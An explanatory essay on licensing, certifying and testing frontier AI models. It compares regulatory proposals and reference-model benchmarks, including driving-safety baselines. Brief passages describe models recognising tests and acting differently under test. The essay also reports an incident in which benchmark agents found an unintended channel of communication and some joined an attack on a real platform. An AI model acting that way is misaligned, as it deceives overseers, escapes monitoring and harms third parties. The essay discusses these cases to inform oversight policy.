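# Licensed Reference Models and Certification Tests for AI: What a Pass Can and Cannot Establish

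## What it means to license, certify and test an AI model

In many industries, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, a company may not sell a dangerous product until somebody has checked it. Since 2023, researchers, officials and some AI companies have proposed similar rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under the strictest proposals, a developer would need the state's permission to build or release such a model, and the model would have to pass a set of tests first.

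Suppose a company has trained a new general-purpose model, which answers questions, writes code and operates other software for its users. The law in the company's home country forbids release without a certificate that the model gives no serious help to an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon. The company needs to know who issues certificates, what the model must do to get one, who runs the tests, and whether the certificate still applies when a new version comes out two months later. The scheme's designers had to settle each of these questions, and a mistake in any of them can result in a dangerous model holding a valid certificate.

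### The basic terms

A licence is legal permission to build, release or test a model where doing so without permission is illegal. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal, gives much the same definition, borrowing from a law dictionary. A certificate is only a third party's statement that a named model version met named criteria on a given date. The certifier is the public or private body that issues it. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), likewise describes certification as written assurance from an independent body. Such assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", according to the field's official vocabulary, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*.

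A certification scheme can exist without a licensing requirement. Ball (2025) proposes that frontier AI developers could opt in to certification by private bodies, and in return the law would shield them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Official usage also blurs the two terms. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the "type certification" the US aviation regulator gives an aircraft design is a government approval. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, treats licensing as "mandatory pre-release certification". To tell which one a bill means, a reader can check what happens to a company that lacks the licence or certificate.

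The criteria usually come from a standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses the international definition of a standard: a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave manufacturers free to make a better pipe. That preference is harder to act on for AI models, because a performance standard requires a good measurement of what the model will do, which is difficult to get. A design requirement can be easier to check. For example, an inspector can use records to check whether a developer removed certain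 virology papers from the training data.

Complying with a standard is voluntary unless a regulation requires it, though a contract can make it commercially necessary, as Winfield and Studley (2023) point out in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*. This leaves gaps in oversight. In Britain, for example, nobody oversees personal care robots in private homes, even though an international safety standard exists for them and the workplace safety regulator arguably has authority over the same robots in hospitals and care homes.

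A benchmark is a standardised set of tests that produces comparable scores. The word comes from rifle testing, where testers fix the rifle to a bench so that the spread of the shots reflects the rifle and not the marksman. Winfield and Studley describe benchmarks as informal standards, because a research community writes them without the drafting and approval procedures of a standards body. Someone must still decide what benchmark score is good enough to count as a pass.

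A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. An audit examines an organisation's records and procedures against a written framework. Regulators may need both, because some of what they want to know is not in the model. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses two relevant terms from the certification literature. "Credence attributes", such as whether a system is safe against rare threats, become visible to outsiders only after many observations, so enough testing can reveal them. "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly a company tested its model before release, never become visible to outsiders, so someone has to examine the company's internal records.

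### From harm to certificate

In Carnahan and Phelps's account, an assessor gathers evidence about an object, somebody decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements, a body issues a statement based on that decision, and later checks support the statement's continuing validity. For an AI model, it helps to start one step earlier, with the reason for the requirements. The sequence then runs from a harm to a pass criterion, a test, a tester, a certificate and surveillance.

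In the biological-weapon case, the harm is an attack by someone who could not have carried it out without the model's help. No laboratory can test for that directly, so the scheme needs a pass criterion. This is the rule that turns test results into a pass or fail, including the threshold and the allowed uncertainty. In a hypothetical example, a model passes if experts judge that no more than 1 percent of its answers to 500 hazardous questions would be useful to an amateur.

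A lot can go wrong in that step. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not establish that the pot is safe. Similarly, a criterion for the model might cover its written answers but leave out what it can do once a user connects it to laboratory software. Cihon and colleagues use the term "means-ends decoupling" for schemes that miss their aim even though applicants meet the criteria. They add that narrow criteria can move a problem elsewhere. For example, a model that refuses every question about viruses would pass the weapons test, but medical students would lose a useful tool.

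The criterion can also be missing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the United States had created a licensing regime in practice while "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The advocacy group ARI (2026) likewise wrote that the administration was preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria". Developers then cannot prepare for the test, and outsiders cannot tell what permission to release a model means.

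A test battery is the fixed or rotating set of tests a model must take for a certificate. Its results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do by trying different prompts, giving it tools, or training it further. Testers who stop early may record a model as harmless when a determined user would have found it dangerous.

Who does the testing also matters. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard, classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in the object. An assessment is first-party if the provider does it, second-party if someone with a user's interest does it, and third-party if the assessor is independent of both. An outside consultant whom the developer controls still counts as first-party, so hiring a well-known security firm does not by itself make a test independent. A regulator protecting consumers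 counts as second-party, and the wording that Gaia-X reproduces has no equivalent of "certification" for second-party attestation. Under these definitions, an agency that tests and approves a model may not be certifying it, although few people use the term that strictly.

The tester and the certifier can be separate bodies. Cihon and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a consulting firm assesses a company's AI system and a government agency then certifies it for the benefit of consumers. The agency might never run the system itself, and its certificate would be only as reliable as the firm's assessment.

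A false pass is a certificate given to a model that should have failed, and a false fail is a refusal of one that should have passed. False passes mostly hurt the public, while false fails hurt the developer and the people who would have used the model. With a given set of tests, a stricter threshold reduces false passes but produces more false fails, so reducing both requires better tests.

Surveillance means the checks made after a certificate is issued, such as incident reports, repeat tests and inspections. ISO gives the example of a fire extinguisher, which needs regular inspection. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued for such checks on AI in a comment to NTIA, because audits before deployment may not fully capture how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings.

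If each of the six links held 95 percent of the time, and the links failed independently, the whole chain would hold only about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). These numbers are illustrative, and real failures probably come in clusters. Even then, the chain cannot be more reliable than its least reliable link.

### The grounding-model idea

One proposal tries to repair the criterion by adding a second model to compare against. No established scheme goes by the name "grounding model"; the term here means a reference model, built under state licence with scientific support, that serves as the standard against which other AI models are checked. (In AI engineering "grounding" usually means tying a model's answers to outside documents or data, which is a different thing.)

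In rough outline, the state would license one or more developers to build a reference model. Scientists would help specify what the reference should do and refuse to do, and would check whether the finished model meets the specification. A developer who wants to sell another model would submit it as a candidate, and testers would run the same tests on both models. The candidate passes unless it does worse than the reference by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the reference gives dangerous help in 1 percent of trials and the margin is half a percentage point. Ignoring sampling error, a candidate would pass at 1.3 percent and fail at 1.8 percent.

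The published proposal closest to a grounding-model scheme is probably *Certified Safe* (2024), which outlines a "model certification process" under a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The agency would oversee a company as it develops and deploys a frontier model, and would examine the model itself but not the applications others build on it. The process would apply only to models whose planned training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold above every model that existed when the proposal was published. The agency would oversee the model the company wants to deploy, while a grounding-model scheme would also have the state license a separate model used for comparison.

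Nobody has a good definition of "safe" for a program that can discuss anything, but testers can at least check whether a new model is no worse than a reference model. Scientists could also spend years studying one reference model, which they could never do for every commercial release.

The weakness also comes from relying on the reference. A candidate that matches the reference shares whatever faults the scientists missed. Its certificate shows that it is equivalent to the reference, and its safety can only be inferred from that. Winfield and Studley quote a definition of benchmarks as reference points that usually carry the connotation of being a "good" standard. In a grounding-model scheme, the licence and the scientific checking have to show that the reference is good. If they do not, even a flawless comparison may establish very little. A candidate may also have abilities the reference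 lacks, and comparing the two gives no guidance on how much risk those abilities should be allowed to add.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to certify than a kettle

A kettle has one job, boiling water, so a tester can list the ways it might hurt someone, check the cord, the element and the cut-off switch, and be nearly done. A lift is more complicated, but it also has one job, with a rated load and a fixed shaft.

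A general-purpose model has no single intended use. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts frontier AI with conventional tools on this point. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how, as a result, developers offer one model through chatbots, programming interfaces or open release, and other companies build it into many different products, possibly in safety-critical sectors. A certificate therefore needs to state its operating domain, meaning the users, tools, tasks and conditions for which it is meant to hold. For example, a pass for a customer-service chatbot is weak evidence about the same model running a laboratory robot.

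Because the model's input is free text, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> inputs just ten tokens long. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and a malicious user can search among those the testers skipped.

The output also varies, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software usually then picks among them partly at random. The same question can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. A single refusal of a dangerous question therefore shows that the model can refuse, but not how often it does.

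Updates are the other practical problem. Developers often replace models, and between releases they can change the standing instructions, the safety filters or the tools a model can use. Unlike a kettle, a certified model can also become more capable after release without any change by the developer. Anderljung and colleagues note that people find new ways to enhance models after deployment, which can change the assessed risk.

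Unlike a kettle, a model may also behave differently in a test than in everyday use if it detects that it is being tested. This ability is called test recognition.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration assigns drugs and medical devices a risk level, and requires more testing and monitoring for riskier and more novel products. Under that rule, a frontier model would get heavy scrutiny. Regulators would still have to decide what to test for, which is harder for a frontier model than for a drug because a drug is meant to treat a particular condition.

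### The calls for licensing in 2023

The main early proposal came from Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They gave three reasons for regulating frontier models: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and capabilities spread quickly. They discussed a licence to deploy, like the approval a drug needs before sale, and possibly a licence to develop, because a model can be stolen before release or used inside the company. Nuclear power similarly has separate construction permits and operating licences. The group thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring it for 2023 models could be excessive.

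In comments to NTIA, OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, the Center for AI Safety wanted certification before release, and SaferAI wanted most of the risk assessment done before training starts. Among the critics, Engine, which represents startups, predicted a "regulatory moat" around large companies, and the International Center for Law and Economics worried that permission requirements would delay even corrections to products already in use. Trail of Bits, a security firm, objected that definitions of AI are broad enough to cover ordinary software. NTIA judged mandatory certification of all AI systems impractical, but left open how to balance proof of safety against easy market entry for high-risk models.

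Governments have since moved closer to the supporters' position on testing, at least in what they ask for. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026.

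## Choosing who may refuse release, and on what grounds

A law that requires testing must also specify what happens when a model does badly. Suppose testers find a week before launch that a new model gives amateurs useful help with a dangerous virus. Under the strictest proposal, the company could not release the model until a regulator was satisfied, while under the mildest it could launch on schedule as long as it published the finding and explained its response.

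The rule for missed deadlines matters almost as much as the veto. In 1938, Congress first gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to keep unsafe new drugs off the market, but the agency had only 60 days to object to each one. Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962, as *Certified Safe* recounts. If a product can go on sale once the deadline passes without an objection, an understaffed agency will let through whatever it does not review in time.

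### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 schematic for a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, proposes the strongest veto. It follows how the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certifies aircraft designs. Development has five phases, and at the end of each the agency must approve a document or an action before the company can continue.

At the first gate, the company reports how much computing power it plans to use, and projects under the threshold leave the process. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials reviews the other projects' applications to begin training. The company must describe the model's design, training data, timetable, and safety and security measures, and predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. It has a reason to forecast honestly, because if it overestimates the model's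 abilities, it pays for precautions it does not need, and if it underestimates them, the agency may pause the run.

While the model trains, the agency and the company write a "certification basis". The agency lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the agency verifies the results. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a card with the conditions of legal release, along with instructions for safety measures that must continue after release.

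Throughout the process, the company has to show that the model is safe, rather than the agency having to show that it is dangerous. The company has to wait if the agency runs late, and if an experiment reveals a danger, the model stays off the market until the company fixes the problem. The agency could also recall a model after release, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024.

*Certified Safe* lists five main difficulties. A company might secretly use an unapproved model in its own offices. The agency might fail to write a complete list of requirements, or the experiments might not show that a model meets them. The computing threshold might miss dangerous models, because small models improve quickly. Mistral-7B, from late 2023, outscored the best model of 2021 with one-fortieth of the parameters. The process might also slow American developers down. Money and inspectors would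 help with secret use, the threshold and the delays. The problems with the requirements and experiments are more serious, because requiring approval without a valid test only delays the release.

### Mandatory certification with a power to block

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also used aviation as his example in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He called for outside testing of every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.

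The detailed terms are in the framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay. It covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A covered company publishes a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator reviews it. A government agency could act in any of four situations:

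- The company has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

This is a weaker veto than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, whereas Anthropic's framework does not require an evaluator to approve each release beforehand. The remedies are fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A dangerous model could reach the public before any of these applied, although a missing or rushed evaluation is itself a violation.

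Anthropic also offers legislators several ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each remedy or barring it from acting on its own view of the risk. Under the second restraint, the agency could do nothing about a danger that government scientists had found if the company and a competent evaluator had both missed it. This restraint protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it also prevents the agency from acting on what only the government knows from classified sources.

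*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to pace the frontier, including the power to block risky training. The speed limit is a compulsory wait before a company can use a much stronger model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants 60 to 90 days in law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. A fixed wait does not depend on anyone's verdict, so it gives testers time even where nobody has agreed on a test. It would not stop the company from selling the model to the public in the meantime.

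### A standards body that industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI in July 2026, and Google has also proposed one. American finance has a broadly similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokerage firms fund it, and it writes rules for them, inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the rules and hears appeals.

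An AI body set up this way could pay industry salaries and revise its tests without waiting for a legislature. If the law forbade release without the body's certificate, a late or negative decision would stop a launch, but a company that disliked a result could leave if membership were voluntary.

The largest members might shape the pass criterion to suit themselves, which would matter more than leniency in any one test. Anthropic suggests a narrower use of industry money, a common fund that pays the evaluators. No developer would then pay its own examiner, and the government could still write the criterion.

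### Private verifiers under government licence

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee the same day. Under the bill, private verifiers judge whether the largest developers manage catastrophic risk adequately, but only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model.

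A verifier needs a licence from the Commerce Department and must submit its planned benchmarks and methods to get one. The department can then approve methods without having to invent them. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. None of these steps delays a release, even if the verifier is slow.

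If a verifier concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, while a final order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. A company that ignores an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

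The bill counts risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a substantial chance of killing people. No test battery can determine whether a model meets this standard, because somebody has to put a value on the benefits.

The emergency power may also be broader than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, a small but steady chance of disaster is always present, so a Secretary who wanted to stop a model might easily satisfy the definition. If a verifier finds a developer's precautions inadequate but sees no imminent danger, the consequences depend on regulations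 that the department has not yet written.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an opt-in scheme in which private bodies would check whether a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Developers that pass would be shielded from lawsuits over misuse of their models. A developer that fails, or is still waiting for a decision, could sell its model without the shield. Ball wants several such bodies to compete so that different approaches are tried.

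The scheme's strength depends on how much developers fear being sued. A company that expects to win such cases gains little by joining, and it may be the company that most needs checking. The scheme also deprives victims of a possible claim against the developer. The *FRONTIER Act* protects the verifiers from liability except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That makes verifiers easier to recruit but removes one reason for them to be careful.

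### Mandatory tests without a veto

OpenAI supported licensing in 2023 but has since changed its position. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes compulsory tests but would not give the tester power to refuse release. Once it had enough staff and equipment, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, would evaluate the capabilities and safeguards of the most capable models before release and recommend improvements. The company would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty.

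This design does the least harm when tests are bad. After a false alarm, the developer faces some embarrassment and has to write an explanation, while under a veto it could lose a product. A new agency can also gain experience before anyone depends on its verdicts.

However, the design leaves the decision with the party with the most to gain from launching. Publication deters a reckless release only if outsiders can judge the finding, and an agency would keep the details of a biological-weapons test secret. The deadline rule also gives developers a reason to lobby against CAISI's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most of what the regime needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

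Milder designs have done better politically so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while those that became law mostly matched what companies already did.

### The case against licensing

In *Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay for the Committee for Justice, Jeffrey Depp accepts that testing is essential but objects to making a test result a condition of release. Depp argues against any government veto because it protects incumbents and misleads the public, and because officials cannot know the right test in advance.

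Fixed compliance costs create the barrier to entry. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but more than the whole budget of many startups. Depp cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all proposed rules for their own industry, which fits both Stigler's theory and a sincere belief that the technology is dangerous, so the proposals are weak evidence of the companies' motives.

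The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's thresholds and those in the *FRONTIER Act* would both exempt nearly all startups. This answers most of the objection, but a company that grows past the threshold takes on the whole cost at once. An established rival would hardly notice the same $20 million, but a new competitor with $500 million in revenue would, because it is 4 percent of that revenue.

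The objection about false guarantees is legal as well as psychological. Depp worries that customers and jurors will take a certificate to mean that the government vouches for the product. Federal approval might also remove an injured person's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device barred patients' claims against its approved design and labelling.

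The legal part of this problem is avoidable. The decision in *Riegel* depended on a statute that expressly displaced additional state safety requirements, and Congress can write an AI statute that expressly preserves them. Anthropic recommends doing so, and Depp also opposes making compliance an automatic defence. It is harder to control how the public reads a certificate. A precise statement of what the testers checked would help, but companies will probably shorten it to "government approved" in their advertising.

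Depp's most fundamental argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that much relevant knowledge does not exist until people act and discover it. A laboratory therefore cannot foresee every way in which a hospital, a bank or a criminal will combine a model with other tools. Depp's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 of them found an unintended way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real AI development platform. Outside investigators spent six days on site and still reached only preliminary conclusions.

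A veto can be useful even though, as Depp rightly says, no finite set of tests can prove a model safe. The tests only need to find a serious danger before release some of the time, and Depp agrees that they do. The July incident came to light through testing. *Certified Safe* also partly answers the complaint about fixed tests, because its requirements are specific to each model, and Ball's competing certifiers are meant to produce the knowledge that Hayek thought a central planner would lack.

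The remaining disagreement is about the size of the harm. Depp prefers continuous testing, monitoring and ordinary liability, under which companies and courts learn from failures. That works well for a coding assistant that deletes files, but badly for a model that helps somebody start a pandemic, because the first failure may be intolerable and the developer could never pay for the damage. The case for a veto is therefore strongest for a short list of catastrophic harms and weakens as the list grows.

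### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, asks in a preliminary essay whether AI has the features that make drug approval work. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as a veto combined with compulsory experiments. The company must experiment on its product before marketing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve it.

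The combination changes how companies behave. New drugs earn more than old ones, so a drug company always has future applications to make and so a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Companies also run more experiments than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standards are usually higher than their own. Both effects would probably carry over to AI companies, which depend heavily on their newest models.

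Other features of drug regulation carry over to AI less well. Drug regulators have a definite product to approve, the molecule, and they know which companies make it and where the experiments take place. They also know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is a common side effect with established measurements and statistics. In AI, the product is hard to define, and nobody can attach a meaningful probability to some of the harms, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. A criterion such as "dangerous help in no more than 1 percent of trials" covers only the dangers that somebody thought to measure. Carpenter suggests that imagining scenarios may matter at least as much as assigning probabilities to them.

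Carpenter also warns that many producers might one day build powerful models where regulators can hardly observe them. *Certified Safe* takes the more hopeful view that there will be few producers because training is so expensive. Both could be right at different times. Ball estimates that the cost of any given capability falls about tenfold within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to build today would cost about $10 million in two years. Refusing one company's model would then keep the capability off the market only for a limited time, unless the rules also covered the cheaper models that followed.

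Carpenter still considers approval possible. It is more feasible while there are few producers, and a government can try parts of it without building a whole FDA for AI. AI rules may also be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so an early mistake need not be permanent.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment is the most obvious legal obstacle to an American veto, because courts distrust rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court held that the censor bears the burden of proof and that any ban before a court ruling must be brief. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and struck down export licensing rules for it, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

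It is much less clear that a trained model, which is mostly a huge file of numbers, counts as speech. A court might treat a licensing rule as a limit on what software does, which would be far easier for the government to defend. A cautious drafter would still plan for a court that treats the model as speech. Anthropic's option of requiring the agency to sue for each remedy fits *Freedman* fairly well. The *FRONTIER Act* is more open to challenge. It gives the developer a hearing in which the Secretary must justify the order, but for up to 45 days no court can review a provisional order, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

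Private certifiers raise a separate legal problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy that a private company helps to run, because the FCC kept the final say. An industry-funded body with its own veto over competitors would be close to the arrangement struck down in *Carter Coal*. Verifiers who only report to the Secretary carry less legal risk.

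An agency also cannot easily base a licensing scheme on an old statute. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, so a lasting veto over frontier models would probably need a new law.

### Regulating the company or the model

Most of these proposals assume that approval should apply to the model. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should instead regulate the companies that build frontier models. Ball points out that developers update models almost weekly, and that future models may learn continuously, so there may be no fixed object to certify. Thresholds also become outdated. Many rules base them on the computing power used in training, which would have missed the first "reasoning" models because much of their ability came from additional training afterwards.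 A fixed threshold also covers more and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

A rule about companies avoids much of this. It can cover all of a company's models, including those used only internally, as well as its security, research practices and risk procedures. This addresses the worry in *Certified Safe* about secret internal use, which a licence to release does not cover. The *FRONTIER Act* mostly takes this approach, since its verifiers assess how a company manages risk rather than passing or failing individual models.

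Thresholds based on a company's finances also leave gaps. The bill requires a verifier only for companies that, over the previous three years, both took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A company could spend $50 billion on training and still be exempt if it took in $5 billion or less. Anthropic's rule would cover that company because it counts either revenue or spending. Neither rule would cover a small company that copied a dangerous capability cheaply.

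Good procedures also do not guarantee a safe model. A careful company can train a model with an ability that nobody expected, and only a test of that model will reveal it. The FAA deals with this in aviation by approving an aircraft's design and separately approving the manufacturer's production facilities. A grounding-model scheme would need a similar division. Testers can only compare the reference with one version of a candidate, so the pass or fail has to apply only to that version. Rules for the company would have to cover internal use, security and the changes it makes between tests.

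## Building a reference model and comparing other models with it

If a government licensed a laboratory to build a reference model and scientists spent a year checking it, testers could treat its answers as correct and mark other models against them. They could instead require other models to be no more dangerous than the reference, or plant faults in copies of it to see whether their tests detect those faults. The choice affects what the laboratory should build, because a model used to mark answers has to be accurate, while one used as a limit on danger only needs a known and tolerable level of risk.

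### Marking answers against the reference

An answer key works where somebody can check each answer independently, as with sums, melting points and computer programs. Even there, measuring agreement with the reference can mislead. If the reference gets 95 percent of a set of chemistry questions right, a candidate that gets every question right scores only 95 percent, while one that repeats all the reference's answers, including its mistakes, scores 100 percent. The problem grows as commercial models surpass the reference, because more of the disagreements are then the reference's mistakes.

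Scientists could correct the key by hand, but testers could then mark candidates against the corrected answers without using the reference. The reference might still save time, because if the two models disagree on 600 of 10,000 questions, experts can check those 600 first. If they stopped there, they would miss any mistake that both models make, and there may be many, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

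Many questions also have several acceptable answers. Two good doctors may recommend different treatments for the same back pain. If the reference model were used as an answer key on disputed moral or political questions, every company would have to sell a model that agrees with the one the state licensed. A reference model is therefore more promising as a baseline for risk than as an authority on what is true.

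### A careful driver as the pass mark

Car regulators already use a baseline of this kind. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, without the driver's input. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Regulators can decide which collisions are preventable by simulating a "competent and careful human driver" in the same situation.

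In one scenario, a car in the next lane cuts in. The simulated driver notices once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding. At 100 km/h, the simulated driver's car travels about 32 metres in those 1.15 seconds. The brakes take a further 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car at about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

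This reference is stable because it consists of a few published numbers, which change only when governments amend the regulation. Anybody can rerun it, but it can still be wrong. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested this driver and a second one that the regulation also offers as guidance. The paper reconstructed 38 real near-crashes from a large American driving study, removed the human driver's reaction from each, and let the simulated drivers respond instead.

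The first simulated driver braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 cases where it braked, typically by half a second, and it crashed three times, while none of the humans had crashed. Its reaction time doesn't depend on how fast the other car moves sideways, and in all three crashes the other car moved over quickly. The second driver never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, by more than two seconds in five of them. In one case it braked for a car two lanes away.

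The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that somebody avoided. But only three of the 685 recorded events from which the sample was drawn were crashes. The human drivers were also mostly under 35 and probably not unusually careful, which makes the first model's slowness look worse. Olleja and colleagues conclude that such models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them. A reference model that reacts too slowly could let an unsafe car pass, and one that is too cautious could fail a car for a collision no human would have prevented.

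The UN has since written rules for fully driverless cars, which must perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A regulator can therefore keep a competent driver as the standard without letting one simulation decide whether a car passes.

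### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compares its software with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". NIEON reacts faster when a danger develops faster, which avoids the main fault in the UN's first model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company makes the criterion stricter or looser by changing NIEON's response time. The software has to match a quicker driver when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist than when it is a vehicle. These choices are sensible, but in a licensing scheme the certifier would have to make them instead of the company under test.

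In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of records in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software and the NIEON model in the position of the driver who had to respond. Waymo's software prevented 12 of 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for NIEON. A lead of two collisions in 16 is small, although the software also had the lower injury risk in every case. NIEON is also a demanding standard, since no human is always attentive.

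The comparison covers only the reaction to a danger. Waymo explains that NIEON starts with whatever the tested car was doing before the conflict began, including its speed. This mattered in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Police reported no injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

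Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, disputes the starting point of the simulation, which begins with the driver at 17 mph and so cannot show whether that speed was too fast. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports his view that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman points to the crossing guard, the other children and the double-parked cars nearby.

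Language models have the same problem. If a candidate model can order laboratory supplies and the reference model cannot, comparing their written answers misses the most important difference between them.

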